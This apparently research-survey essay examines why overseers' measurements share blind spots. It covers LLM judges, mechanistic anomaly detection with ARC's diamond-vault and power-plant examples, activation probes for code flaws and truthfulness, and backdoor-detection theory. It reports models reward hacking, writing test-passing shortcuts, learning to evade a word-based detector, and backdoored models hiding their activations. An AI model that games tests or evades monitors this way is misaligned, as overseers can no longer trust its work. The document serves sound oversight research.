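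The judge had evidently been able to solve the problems all along. When it merely looked at a finished answer, it judged how plausible the answer seemed, and a convincing mistake passed. Once the judge has committed to an answer, the measurement becomes a match between two solutions. A wrong answer passes only if the judge makes the same mistake itself, which gives a simple limit:

```
share of wrong answers accepted  ≤  1 − the judge's own accuracy on those problems
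```

The judge solved about 93% of the problems, so the limit was about 7%. It accepted 72%, which proved that its supposedly recomputed answers depended on the answer it was shown.

The remedy also worked as a training reward when the judge solved each problem without seeing the model's answer. Over three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The new reward prevented the deception, but the model's accuracy at mathematics stayed about the same.

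A judge that commits to its own answer first no longer accepts whatever looks right, but it still accepts any mistake it would make too, so a shared blind spot remains. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that capable models often make the same mistakes. Liu's jurors also solved each problem independently, yet they still agreed on some wrong answers. Zhou acknowledges that strongly correlated errors would weaken the protection.

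The test was also favourable because the judge solved 93% of the problems, while the restricted answer format held the model it was judging to about 20%. An overseer of a system more capable than its judges would face the opposite situation. The method needs a final answer that software can match exactly, which an essay or a research plan doesn't have.

In Zhou's programming experiment, committing to a solution first did not help the weaker judge. A small model wrote 16 programs for each problem, and a judge picked the one it rated highest. For a judge with 8 billion parameters, committing first cut the gap between its approval rate and the true success rate of its picks from 38 to 23 percentage points. For a judge with 1.7 billion, the gap grew from 59 to 64 points because most of the solutions it committed to were wrong.

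## Asking whether the readings arose for the usual reason

A judge that solves a problem for itself still only compares one result with another. Mechanistic anomaly detection examines how a result was produced, and flags cases where a model gives its usual output for an unusual internal reason. A power plant that generates its own power and one that secretly buys it give the same readings, but the readings have different causes. The method might therefore cover blind spots that no comparison of readings can.

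### The replica in the vault

Christiano's version, in the 2022 Alignment Research Center (ARC) post, starts with a model that predicts what the cameras in a diamond vault will show. Researchers first collect cases where they are confident that nobody interfered with the cameras. In those cases the model often predicts footage of a diamond staying put, which is very specific because millions of pixels have to match from frame to frame and cameras at different angles have to agree. The researchers then look for an explanation of how the model's weights produce this prediction. When the model makes the same prediction in a new case, they check whether the explanation still applies.

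This differs from looking for odd inputs. A model may handle a strange-looking case in the ordinary way, or handle an ordinary-looking one strangely.

In Christiano's example, a robber takes the diamond and puts a fake in its place between two frames of video. The image doesn't change. Normally it stays the same because light reflects off an arrangement of atoms that stays the same. Here it stays the same because the robber studied the diamond and made something that reflects light in the same way, so the original explanation fails. Christiano argues that it would fail even for a replica with every atom in the right place. The atoms in a vault normally stay put because small disturbances can't move them, whereas here a huge disturbance happened to leave everything as it was. (An owner who just wants a diamond would lose nothing by that swap, but the method would flag it anyway.)

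The cameras work throughout and accurately show what is in front of them. The robber has exploited a shared blind spot without tampering with any camera. The method can detect this, at least in theory, because the explanation covers both how the thing in the vault came to be there and the path from the vault to the camera.

This approach remains theoretical because Christiano had no adequate definition of an explanation. ARC hoped to build one from heuristic arguments, which fall short of proof and which new evidence can overturn. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a later account from ARC, describes a plan to monitor training for structure as it appears in a model, then use that structure to estimate how the model behaves. *Returning to ARC*, by the organisation's returning executive director, still describes the core agenda as finding mechanistic explanations and using them to detect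 misalignment.

### How far back an explanation goes

Tampering changes the path from the world to the measurement. A shared blind spot doesn't change that path, so anything unusual must lie earlier, in how the measured state arose. Whether the method detects it depends on how far back its explanation of the readings goes.

Suppose that in every trusted case an old gas turbine generated the power, and all three meters on the delivery line read 100. At least three explanations fit those cases equally well:

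| Explanation for the readings | Old turbine generates | New solar panels generate | Plant buys power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power on the line drives the meters | applies | applies | applies |
| The old turbine drives the power on the line | applies | fails | fails |
| The plant's own equipment drives the power on the line | applies | applies | fails |

The overseer wants the last explanation. A detector using the shortest one would miss the purchase, while a detector using the one that names the turbine would catch it but also raise an alarm about the solar panels. The trusted cases give no reason to prefer the last explanation, because the turbine was the plant's own equipment in all of them.

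The explanation also has to describe the predictor's own calculation. If the predictor forecasts the meter readings from customers' demand alone, no explanation of its output can include the generator.

Christiano recognised the problem with harmless novelty. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in training, the method may treat a clever new defence with the same suspicion as a hacked camera. Christiano expected this to be much more serious than false alarms in familiar situations, where a scheme for weighing several reasons at once could help:

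```
p_k = how often reason k produced good readings in training

a set S of reasons is plausibly good if
    sum of p_k over S  ≥  (1 − ε) × sum of all p_k

score of a new case = the smallest share of its prediction
                      that any plausibly good set explains
```

The constant ε should be larger than the share of good readings that arose for bad reasons in training. Suppose the old turbine accounts for 97% of the plant's good readings, a new turbine for 2% and secret power purchases for 1%. If ε is 1.5%, a plausibly good set can leave out the purchases but not the new turbine, so the method flags only the purchases. If ε is 2.5%, a set can leave out either one, and the method flags both. If ε is 0.5%, it flags neither. To choose ε well, the overseer needs to know roughly how often the plant bought power in training, which they can't learn from the readings.

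To handle new situations, Christiano proposes using two measurements, a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. If nobody tries to steal the diamond, or if the AI stops a thief in some novel way, both readings are good because the diamond is safe. If a robber fakes both readings, they are good for separate reasons. So the method should look for the last event on which both readings depend and ignore anything unusual before it. A single measurement couldn't pick out this event, because every step leading to the reading would fit equally well.

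This remedy probably helps with clever defences, but it can't detect shared blind spots. The last thing the three meters have in common is the power on the line, and the purchase comes before it. The remedy therefore doesn't flag the purchase, for the same reason it doesn't flag a clever defence. A replica with the right weight would presumably pass too, since the camera and the plate would both be responding to one object that looks like a diamond and weighs the same.

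Roger and colleagues illustrate a similar idea with an imaginary helper, Rob the Robot, who understands only how the predictor works on trusted cases. Rob reads through the calculation for one measurement and guesses the others. In an untampered case, he recognises the step that works out whether the diamond is there and expects the other measurements to be positive. In a tampered case, the calculation looks strange to him, and he can't tell what the others will show. At the power plant, Rob would find the step that works out the power on the line and guess 100 for the other two meters, which would be correct whether the plant generated the power or bought it.

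### Removing part of the plan

ARC has also considered using the fragility of tampering to separate it from harmless novelty. The test needs a predictor that forecasts the readings from a list of the AI's proposed actions. The tester removes some of the actions and runs the predictor again. As in the two-camera argument, removing one of two camera hacks leaves the cameras in conflict, whereas removing the lock from an honest plan lets the robber in, and every camera shows an empty vault. A plan fails the test if removing some subset of its actions makes the readings incoherent.

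The test gives the following results for three plans at the power plant:

| Plan | Forecast for the whole plan | Forecast with one action removed |
|---|---|---|
| Run two turbines at 50 megawatts each | 100, 100, 100 | 50, 50, 50 |
| Buy 50 megawatts from each of two suppliers | 100, 100, 100 | 50, 50, 50 |
| Deliver nothing and fake each of the three meters | 100, 100, 100 | 100, 100, 0 |

Only the tampering plan fails the test. Buying power passes, as honest work does, because removing part of either plan lowers all the readings together. Removing different actions would not help the test detect the purchases, because an action that leaves the meters alone can change only how much power the plant generates or buys, and the three meters agree whatever those amounts are.

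The test would catch blind-spot plans that satisfy each measurement separately. If an AI replaced the diamond with a shiny piece of glass, a hard rock and a box labelled "Diamond", removing the rock would spoil only the hardness reading. The test misses plans in which one action satisfies every measurement at once.

It also works badly for code. In a correct `factorize` function, deleting the check for non-integers makes the test with 1.5 fail while the others still pass, so the honest program looks like tampering. Cutting `return 2 * x` down to `return 2` also leaves one test passing and one failing, which exposes the doubling function, but only by luck. The method flags so many correct programs that a flag is little evidence that a program is wrong.

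The fragility test also has problems unrelated to blind spots. An AI might hire people or build another AI to do the tampering. If half of the first AI's actions are removed, the hired people will probably do either the whole job or none of it, and the readings stay coherent either way. The test could instead remove parts of the explanation for why the plan works, such as "the hired people will alter the second camera". But an honest plan also works for reasons like "gravity is constant", and it is far from clear what a predictor would forecast without that reason.

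Like traces of failed tampering, outside attackers are a problem for the test. If an honest AI defends both cameras against a robber, removing one defence makes the forecast incoherent, so the AI fails.

Removing part of a plan may also be difficult in practice. Someone could delete sentences from a plan written in plain English, but a capable AI may pass its plan to the predictor in an internal code that people can't read, and nobody has shown how to remove one meaningful part of such a code. There are also about a billion ways to choose which actions to remove from a plan with 30 actions, although an efficient search might not need to try them all.

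People still disagree about how often harmless novelty would set off the basic method. Optimists expect false alarms only in outlandish situations, while pessimists expect one whenever a robber brings an unfamiliar drill. Without a working algorithm, it is hard to settle the dispute or even state it exactly. A reason can also be described so broadly that it covers different behaviors. An AI that always picks the cheapest way to make the meters read 100 might generate power during training and buy it later when prices fall. If its reason is described as picking the cheapest option, it acted for its usual reason both times.

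### Quirky language models

Experiments on real models have used simpler stand-ins for an explanation. Johnston and colleagues trained two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer questions correctly when a name like Alice appears in the prompt and to follow a faulty rule when a name like Bob appears. In one addition task, which *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* also uses, the faulty rule adds one to the first digit of every sum, so 12 + 14 = 36 counts as correct.

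The researchers gave their detectors only the easiest quarter of the questions, each with one of four Alice-like names. They tested the detectors on the hardest quarter, with 12 new Alice-like names and 12 Bob-like ones. Earlier versions of the datasets had just one name of each kind, so a detector could do well by flagging any name other than Alice. Adding names made detection harder on most tasks.

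Many of the detectors measure how far a case's activations lie from those of the trusted cases. The Mahalanobis distance, for example, counts a deviation as larger if the trusted cases vary little in that direction. Other detectors come closer to testing why the readings arose. They estimate how much the answer would change if the output of one part of the model were replaced with its average, and look for cases where the parts that affect the answer are not the usual ones.

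Here AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a Bob case as more anomalous than an Alice case:

| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

No detector worked across all models and tasks. Arithmetic was easy for the detectors, but on Llama the best results for the other subjects ranged from 0.56 to 0.74. On three of those subjects, Llama hadn't properly learned to behave differently for Bob, so there may have been nothing to detect. But the detectors also did poorly on populations and sentiment, where Llama had learned to do so.

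Bob's faulty rule sometimes gives the right answer, and the detectors did about as well on those cases as on the others. With the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral, the average AUROC was 0.83 where Alice and Bob agreed and 0.79 where they didn't. This is encouraging for the idea of checking reasons, because a detector can pick up a difference inside the model even when the output is the same. It also means that an alarm doesn't show that the answer is wrong.

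The methods that came closer to testing why the readings arose had no clear advantage. EleutherAI, which ran these experiments, reports in *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* that none of its new methods consistently beat simple ones that use only activations. After the Llama results, the group called its findings discouraging and gave the work lower priority. *MAD research update 2*, also from EleutherAI, reports that the distance between the average Alice and Bob activations, compared with their overall spread, was a good predictor of success. The averages were closer together in Llama than in Mistral.

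This suggests that the detectors will probably miss shared blind spots. Johnston and colleagues trained their models to have two distinct modes, and the detectors still failed when the modes were close together. A measurement predictor gets no such training to separate generated power from bought power.

### Attributing an output to trusted cases

*Functional Attribution* makes many small random changes to a model's weights instead of examining its activations. After each change, it measures how strongly the altered model favours the original output on the new case, and how well it performs on the trusted cases. If the two measurements rise and fall together, the new case and the trusted cases probably depend on the same parts of the model. For example, two photographs of aeroplanes may both rely on the part that recognises wings, so damage to that part affects both. An image that the model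 labels "aeroplane" because of a planted checkerboard pattern responds differently to the weight changes.

The method kept working in settings where other detectors did worse. In one test, the researchers trained a backdoored language model to make its activations look normal whenever the trigger appeared. Four activation-based detectors scored between 0.37 and 0.91, and the new method scored 1.00. Another model changed its behaviour if the user's biography described a software engineer. On that model, the older detectors scored at most 0.76 and the new method scored 0.98.

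It also separated Alice from Bob perfectly on addition. But the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones, and ordinary detectors had already reached 1.00 on addition with the harder test. So the result doesn't show whether the method would work on the subjects where the other detectors failed on Llama. The method is also slow, taking about 12 seconds per case on a model with 2 billion parameters, compared with roughly a tenth of a second for methods that read activations.

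The method also requires people to trust how the model arrived at its output in the trusted cases, as well as the output itself, and this requirement matters more for blind spots. In an image experiment, the researchers added pictures with the backdoor trigger to the trusted set. When these made up 5% of the set, the AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.93 for the simplest version of the method and from nearly 1.00 to 0.88 for another. These declines are fairly small, but people can at least look for a trigger, whereas a plant that quietly bought power during the trusted period leaves the same readings as one that didn't.

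Even with a clean trusted set, the method might not flag the purchase. If the predictor only works out the power on the line, it uses the same weights for an honest plant as for an idle one. Changes to those weights would affect both forecasts alike, so the idle plant would look normal. Nobody has tested this, but it follows from how the method works.

### Errors that spread and errors that don't

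The methods so far look for an unusual reason inside a model, while Suhr, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken (2026), in *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies*, look for one in recorded data about the world. They treat every quantity as having a true value and a recorded value. A measurement anomaly changes only the recorded value, so it doesn't affect other quantities. A mechanistic anomaly changes how the true value arises, which can also affect quantities that depend on it.

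Their method needs a diagram of what causes what, and it favors explanations in which few things went wrong. Suppose the power plant keeps records of fuel burned, power delivered and customers' payments, where fuel normally determines power and power determines payments. If someone hacks the power record of an idle plant that delivers nothing, that record conflicts with both the fuel and payment records, and a single false record explains both conflicts. If the plant instead buys the power it delivers, the power record conflicts with the fuel record but fits the payment record, which points to a change in how the plant got its power.

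This is the distinction between tampering and a blind spot, but drawing it requires both the fuel record and the payments. Without the payments, a hacked record and a purchase look the same. Suhr and colleagues prove that the two kinds of anomaly can be impossible to tell apart, even with unlimited data, when nothing further depends on the quantity. Without the fuel record, there is no anomaly to classify, because 100 megawatts and the matching payments are normal.

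An AI could also defeat the preference for simple explanations. If the plant delivers nothing and the AI falsifies both the power and the payment records, the data look as if the AI had bought the power. The method also assumes that records don't influence the system they describe. If a controller adjusts the turbine based on the meter reading, a hacked meter changes the turbine's real output, so the measurement anomaly spreads beyond the meter.

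The researchers tested their method on 5,000 New York taxi trips. It correctly flagged a recorded distance of 9.4 miles on a 12-second trip, which would have required travelling at more than three times the speed of sound. The start and end points, the time and the fare all fitted a very short ride, so the recorded distance was wrong.

The top mechanistic anomalies included two fares of exactly $52 for trips to or from John F. Kennedy airport, which have a flat fare regardless of distance. They also included a $220 fare for a 45-second trip that covered no distance, which the researchers consider possibly fraudulent. Something other than time and distance had set all three fares, and the method gave them the same label. A person had to know about the airport's flat fare to distinguish those two trips from the possible fraud.

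## Comparing the readings with what the model knows

The taxi records didn't include the airport's flat fare, so a person had to supply that fact. A large language model would probably have learned it already. This is the main reason to hope that looking inside a model could expose a shared blind spot. The proof that identical readings get identical verdicts covers only detectors that work from readings, and a model's activations may encode facts that no measurement records. If a probe could detect from the activations that the power plant is buying its electricity, the overseer would have a reason to doubt three accurate meters that all show 100.

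This works only under three conditions. The model must represent the outcome, which it may not do if nothing in its training depended on the outcome. The probe's training data must single out the outcome, which they don't if another property fits the labels equally well. Finally, reading the representation must be feasible. Even when the activations contain the evidence, extracting it may take too much computation, or nobody may know how to do it.

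### What a model has reason to represent

A measurement predictor is a poor source of information about a difference that no measurement records, because it can predict the readings correctly without representing that difference.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) considers a model that correctly predicts a camera will keep showing a diamond after a robber tampers with the camera. The paper argues that the model must have taken the tampering into account somewhere to predict the footage. The same argument doesn't apply to the doubling function, because its flaw doesn't affect the test results.

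Most predictors start out as pretrained language models, though, and pretraining on millions of programs often rewards a model for distinguishing correct code from subtly wrong code. Further training to predict test results doesn't reward the model for keeping that distinction, but doesn't necessarily erase it.

Security flaws are one way to check this, because a function that is open to attack can pass every ordinary test. In *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, Wiryadi (2026) trained a probe on pairs of Python functions, one flawed and one fixed, covering four types of weakness. Wiryadi then tested the probe on 147 real vulnerabilities of other types, each of which developers had fixed by changing a single function. The probe gave the flawed version the higher risk score in 61% to 67% of cases, depending on which of five models supplied the activations.

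Asking the same models directly worked less well. Their written verdicts were the same for both versions of a function in 72% to 97% of cases. Wiryadi also ranked the versions by each model's probability of answering "yes", but even with the best prompt for each model, this put the flawed version first only 45% to 58% of the time. The activations therefore seem to hold some information that is missing from the answers, but the advantage is small. A detector that gets a third of the pairs wrong isn't much use on its own, and the probe's lead over prompts that let the model reason first was statistically significant for only one of the five models.

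High scores for predicting code correctness can be misleading. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) compared several ways of using a model's internal states to predict whether a program it wrote would pass its tests. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.88 for ranking passing programs above failing ones. Methods trained on one programming language and tested on another scored between 0.67 and 0.81.

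These figures mix programs written for different problems, so a probe can do well just by recognising hard problems, on which most attempts fail. When Campos and colleagues compared only programs written for the same problem, the scores after a change of language fell to between 0.58 and 0.64. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) gives a further reason for caution, because its probe reads the model's state after the prompt but before the model writes any code. No bug exists yet, so the probe can only be detecting something about the problem and the model's chances of solving it. Such a probe would rate the doubling function as likely to be correct, since adding two numbers is easy.

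Activations may reveal more about what the readings miss in a model that acts than in one that only predicts readings. An AI that runs a power plant and buys electricity has to find a supplier and place an order, so its activations presumably represent the purchase at some point, whatever the meters show. This depends on the AI having planned around the gap in the measurements.

### Knowing and unknowing exploitation

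If a coding model writes `2 * x` because it has noticed the gap in the tests, its activations probably contain information about that gap. But if it writes `2 * x` by mistake and would call the function correct if asked, its activations may contain nothing for a probe to find.

*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides data on both cases from 173,561 runs in which Qwen3-8B, a small open model, tried to solve competition programming problems. The model could edit the tests in one version of the task, while in the other it could cheat only through its program, for example by recognising the example inputs and printing stored answers. Twelve hidden tests per problem gave evidence of whether a program was correct, and another model, GPT-5.4, labelled most of the runs as either honest work or shortcuts.

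In the read-only version, a shortcut exploits a shared blind spot without tampering: the visible tests work correctly, and the program passes all of them. Among runs that passed, a probe on Qwen3-8B's internal states while it wrote its code separated shortcuts from honest work with an AUROC of 0.993. Comparing test results could not have separated them, because the results were the same.

It was also an easy case. A table of stored answers is obvious in a program, and Qwen3-8B scored 0.995 over all read-only runs when simply prompted to act as a monitor, compared with 0.997 for the probe. The model also didn't need to hide the shortcut, because its instructions were to pass by any means and listed stored answers as acceptable. With those sentences removed, only 37 of 4,000 runs contained a shortcut. The detectors caught 70% to 87% of these while flagging at most 0.4% of honest runs.

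Reading internal states worked better than reading words once the model was trained against a word-based detector. Jiang and colleagues penalised shortcuts using a detector based on word frequencies, and the model learned to write shortcuts with few comments, which the detector missed. Cheating returned to 46% of the passing solutions in training. A probe of internal states that was not used in this training still flagged 96% of the shortcuts. But resisting evasion didn't require internal states, since the model also failed to evade a detector that used simple features of the code's structure and stored values.

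The more serious limitation is in the labels. The researchers count an honest mistake as honest, even if it passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones. In the first round of labelling, the judge saw 41,252 read-only runs that had passed the visible tests:

| Judge's label | Runs |
|---|---|
| Honest and correct | 16,408 |
| Shortcut | 16,490 |
| Honest but wrong | 8,354 |

Almost all the shortcuts were also wrong, so honest mistakes made up about a third of the fake positives. A detector that followed these labels perfectly would let all of those honest mistakes through.

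The same gap remained after training with the probe. When the reward depended only on the visible tests, 82–91% of the model's passing solutions were cheats. A strong penalty based on the probe's score cut this to 1–5% and raised the share of attempts that passed honestly from 5–8% to 27–32%. But only 16–17% of attempts were honest and also passed the hidden tests, so roughly four in ten honest passes were still wrong. The penalty removed most of the knowing exploitation, but the model still wrote incorrect programs that passed the visible tests by accident.

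The detector is meant to catch cheating, so this doesn't make it a failure. But an overseer who wants working code gets a broken program that passes every test, whether the model cheated or made mistakes the tests can't detect.

### Two reporters that fit the same labels

Even if the model represents the outcome, someone still has to train a probe, or a larger add-on that answers questions, to report it. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that such training could produce, both of which answer questions like "Is the diamond in the vault?"

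The direct translator converts the prediction model's representation of the world into human terms. For example, if the model represents what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's coordinates and checks whether they lie inside the vault. The human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video to infer what a person who saw them would believe, and outputs that belief.

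The two give the same answer whenever the person would be right, so they have the same loss on training data containing only such cases. If the person labelled even a few cases wrongly, the simulator has a lower loss because it reproduces the mistakes.

When the labels come from tests instead of people, the simulator's job is simpler still, since it only has to report whether the tests pass:

| Function | Test results | Label from the tests | Reporter of the truth | Reporter of the readings |
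|---|---|---|---|---|
| `x + y` | pass, pass | correct | correct | correct |
| `x - y` | fail, fail | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| `2 * x` | pass, pass | correct | wrong | correct |

The trusted data contains no functions like `2 * x`, so both reporters fit it perfectly. Adding `2 * x` with the label from the tests would be worse, because the truthful reporter would then score lower for answering correctly.

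One remedy is to get labels from someone who knows more than the observer. Christiano and colleagues imagine a trusted person who operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels what happened. Suppose people could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera software. The operator exploits number 9, while the observer thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer gives wrong answers in training, but one that simulates a more careful observer, who checks all hundred, fits every label. That second reporter would still fail on a trick that no person could have thought of.

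This is a worst-case argument. The three authors want a method that works however the model thinks, so they reject a proposal as soon as they find one plausible way for it to fail. They claim only that it isn't obvious which reporter ordinary training would produce, not that it would produce the simulator.

Experiments with real probes show that the choice of labels can determine what a detector finds. Jiang and colleagues trained the same detectors on two sets of labels. One set marked every shortcut, while the other marked only successful shortcuts, meaning those that passed the visible tests and failed the hidden ones. In the version with editable tests, detectors trained on every shortcut recognised shortcuts with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.998. Those trained only on successful shortcuts scored between 0.13 and 0.65, and most did worse than guessing. Only 294 of the 11,003 shortcuts in that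 part of the training data counted as successful, so the narrower labels trained the detectors to treat a typical shortcut as harmless.

Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, used labels that are even further from the outcome. They trained two versions of each of three models, one on ordinary instructions and one on examples of reward hacking, and trained a classifier to tell from the activations which version was writing. On versions trained on a mixture of both kinds of example, the classifier's results agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's judgments of the answers, with F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms, of 0.76 to 0.95. But the classifier could have learned to use any consistent difference between the two original versions, including style. GPT-4o's judgments of the text are also themselves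 measurements.

Campos and colleagues count a program as correct if it passes its whole test suite, so a wrong program that the suite misses would be labeled "correct" in their data. They also tried to predict whether a model's own yes-or-no verdict on a program was right. To do this, they looked for the part of the activations that decides the verdict, copied it from one program's run into another's, and checked whether the verdict followed. In some layers of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, it did so 91% to 95% of the time. Although this part of the activations largely determined the verdict in those layers, after a change of programming language it was no better than a random part at showing whether the verdict was right, with AUROCs of 0.52 to 0.58.

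Cleaner examples might help a probe learn the right property, but one attempt at this gave disappointing results. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, looked for a direction in a model's activations along which correct programs score higher than incorrect ones. They tried 576 configurations of method, model and data, and none was best throughout. On BigCodeBench, a set of practical Python tasks, the best recipe picked the one correct program out of four in 71% to 77% of cases. When the researchers instead fitted the direction to tasks and programs written by a language model, the same recipe scored 16% to 28%, compared with 25% for guessing.

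The researchers suspected that the direction was picking up incidental differences, such as variable names and coding style, so they made new training pairs by introducing one small fault into a correct program, for example by changing `a + b` to `a - b`. On BigCodeBench, directions fitted to these pairs separated new pairs of the same kind very accurately, but didn't transfer to choosing among model-written programs. Even when the fault is the only difference between the programs in a training pair, a probe can learn something like "this line looks edited", which is of little use for detecting ordinary mistakes.

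Probes that classify plain-language statements as true or false have a similar problem. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on simple factual statements in some early layers got the negated versions almost completely backwards, with an AUROC near 0. A probe could do this by detecting whether two things belong together. Paris and France do, so it would accept both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France". Probes in the middle layers handled negation well, so choosing a different layer solved this particular problem. But scores on the original statements were nearly perfect in both sets of layers, so finding the problem required testing negated statements.

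*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) finds that some truth probes work across many subjects while others fail badly, and warns that new kinds of deception may get past even a detector trained on varied examples. It also reports that post-training, the stage that turns a language model into an assistant, makes the model's internal representations of sycophantic lies less similar to those of other falsehoods. Sycophantic lies tell people what they want to hear, so a probe trained on other falsehoods may be least reliable on the false answers that a human judge would be most willing to accept.

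### Evidence that is present but hard to read

Correct labels don't help if no practical reporter could learn from them. In December 2022 Paul Christiano, writing for the Alignment Research Center, explored this possibility with an example from number theory.

The Fermat test is a quick check of whether a number n is prime. It picks a smaller number a, the base, and raises it to the power n:

```
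n passes for base a if   a^n = a   (mod n)
```

The note "mod n" means that two numbers count as equal if they leave the same remainder when divided by n. A prime passes for every base. Almost every other number fails for many bases, so trying a second or third base usually shows that it isn't prime. But 561, which equals 3 × 11 × 17, passes for every base. Trying more bases doesn't help, just as adding more meters on the delivery line wouldn't help at the power plant.

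The number 561 passes because of a coincidence. For any prime p that doesn't divide a, a^(p−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. The prime factors of 561 are 3, 11 and 17, which give exponents of 2, 10 and 16, and these all happen to divide 560. So a^560 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any of the three primes that doesn't divide a, and multiplying by a shows that a^561 and a leave the same remainder. If one of the primes does divide a, both remainders are 0. A real prime passes simply because it is prime, so two different mechanisms lead to the same reading for every possible base.

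A better test, Miller–Rabin, can tell the two apart. It uses the fact that if n is an odd prime, only 1 and −1 give 1 when squared. With base 2, the calculation is:

```
2^140  =  67                 (mod 561)
2^280  =  67 × 67  =  4,489
       =  8 × 561 + 1  =  1  (mod 561)
```

Squaring 67 gives 1, but 67 is neither 1 nor −1, which is the same as 560 here. So 561 can't be prime.

The usual fast way to compute 2^561 is by repeated squaring, and one standard version passes through 2^35, 2^70, 2^140 and 2^280. The Fermat test therefore produces 67 as an intermediate result but doesn't use it. Someone who knows what to look for can read it off with almost no extra computation. But a linear probe trained on examples would probably not discover the rule about square roots, and mathematicians knew the Fermat test long before they found tests like Miller–Rabin in the 1970s. Christiano sees no obvious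 way to turn the weaker test into the stronger one automatically.

The example also shows that a search can exploit a gap without any knowledge of it. Suppose a program uses the Fermat test to look for a prime between 558 and 562. There isn't one, but 561 passes for every base, so the program returns it. Nothing in the program represents the factors of 561. Christiano worries about an AI that similarly chooses actions by trying many on a predictor until one leads to good-looking sensor readings. If the predictor doesn't distinguish real success from tampering, the AI could end up tampering without "knowing" it, and so couldn't report the tampering when asked.

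Christiano calls this situation extremely weird and accepts that people might not want to call it an alignment failure, since the AI has concealed nothing. But the consequences could be just as bad, and he thinks the word "knowledge" is too vague to serve as an excuse. If no efficient test can separate the mechanisms, rewarding honest answers doesn't help, because there is no suitable reporter for training to find. Studying the model's inner workings has the same problem.

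Nobody knows whether such cases exist. Christiano had no example of two clearly different mechanisms that no known efficient method could tell apart, and even primality turned out to have good tests. Still, in 2022 he guessed there was only about a 20% chance that some precise version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. Nobody had yet stated the claim precisely.

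One of his fallback plans is to make sensors so robust that nobody can fool them by accident, and then to look for signs that an AI is trying to fool them. This suits tampering better than blind spots, because a programmer can accidentally write a bug that the tests miss. Another is to keep checking how hard it is for an AI to answer questions about what is happening. If it became difficult, that would at least warn an overseer that the model might no longer represent the outcome, although the checks need questions with known answers.

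A later theorem shows that a difference can be present in a program's code and still be infeasible to find. *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2025) analyses a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker picks a function f, receives a randomly chosen trigger input, and builds a second function, f*, which gives a different answer on the trigger but agrees with f almost everywhere else. The defender receives either f with an ordinary input or f* with the trigger, with equal probability. The defender can read the function's complete code and must decide which pair they received.

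With unlimited computing time, the defender nearly always wins if f* differs from f on few enough inputs. With a realistic amount of time, no method does noticeably better than guessing if the function can be any circuit of moderate size. The second result relies on the cryptographic assumptions that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and that programs can be scrambled so that no efficient observer can tell which of two equivalent programs a scrambled version came from.

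The theorem is weaker evidence about trained models than it may seem. The attacker scrambles the code deliberately, and the researchers think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like their construction, although a trained network can be hard to decipher in a looser sense. Also, for any one f*, a program with the trigger written into it is an efficient detector. The theorem rules out an efficient general method of finding such a detector from the code alone.

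Detection is easy for some simpler functions, such as decision trees. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to its input and then outputs an answer. If all inputs are equally likely, a change that affects very few of them must come after an unusually long series of tests. The defender can therefore detect it by counting the tests applied to the input, without running the tree on any other input.

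The overseer of a real AI also has access to the model's training process and data, an advantage the defender in the game lacks. In the game, the attacker builds f from a secret key, and anyone with the key could easily spot the trigger. Christiano and colleagues suggest that access to training might give an overseer enough information to do something similar, even if the finished network is hard to read.

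## Measuring something new

The Miller–Rabin test exposes 561 because it uses something that the Fermat test ignores for every base. To close a shared blind spot, a new measurement must likewise give different readings for two states, s and s', that the existing measurements can't tell apart:

```
m(s) = m(s')    but    m_new(s) ≠ m_new(s')
```

Suppose the power plant turns 40% of the energy in its fuel into electricity. Generating 100 megawatts then uses 250 megawatts of fuel, while buying 100 megawatts uses none:

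| Meter | What it measures | All generated | All bought | 60 generated, 40 bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three on the delivery line | g + b | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| A fourth on the delivery line | g + b | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| A fuel meter | g ÷ 0.4 | 250 | 0 | 150 |

Only the fuel meter changes the kernel. It adds the row (2.5, 0), which maps (1, −1) to 2.5 instead of zero, so the overseer can work out g and b separately. The fuel meter doesn't have to be very accurate. If its readings are off by up to 10 megawatts, the estimate of g is off by at most 4, so the plant can hide only a small purchase.

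### Why agreement doesn't show where to look

The overseer would get three matching delivery readings whether the meters missed nothing, missed the source of the power, or missed something else, such as pollution from the chimney.

If the plant was honest throughout, its old records don't help with choosing a new measurement. In those records, the fuel reading is always 2.5 times the delivery reading, so a fuel meter looks as redundant as a fourth delivery meter. A fuel meter proves useful only when that ratio changes, and the records contain no such day. The idea of measuring fuel has to come from someone who knows how power plants work.

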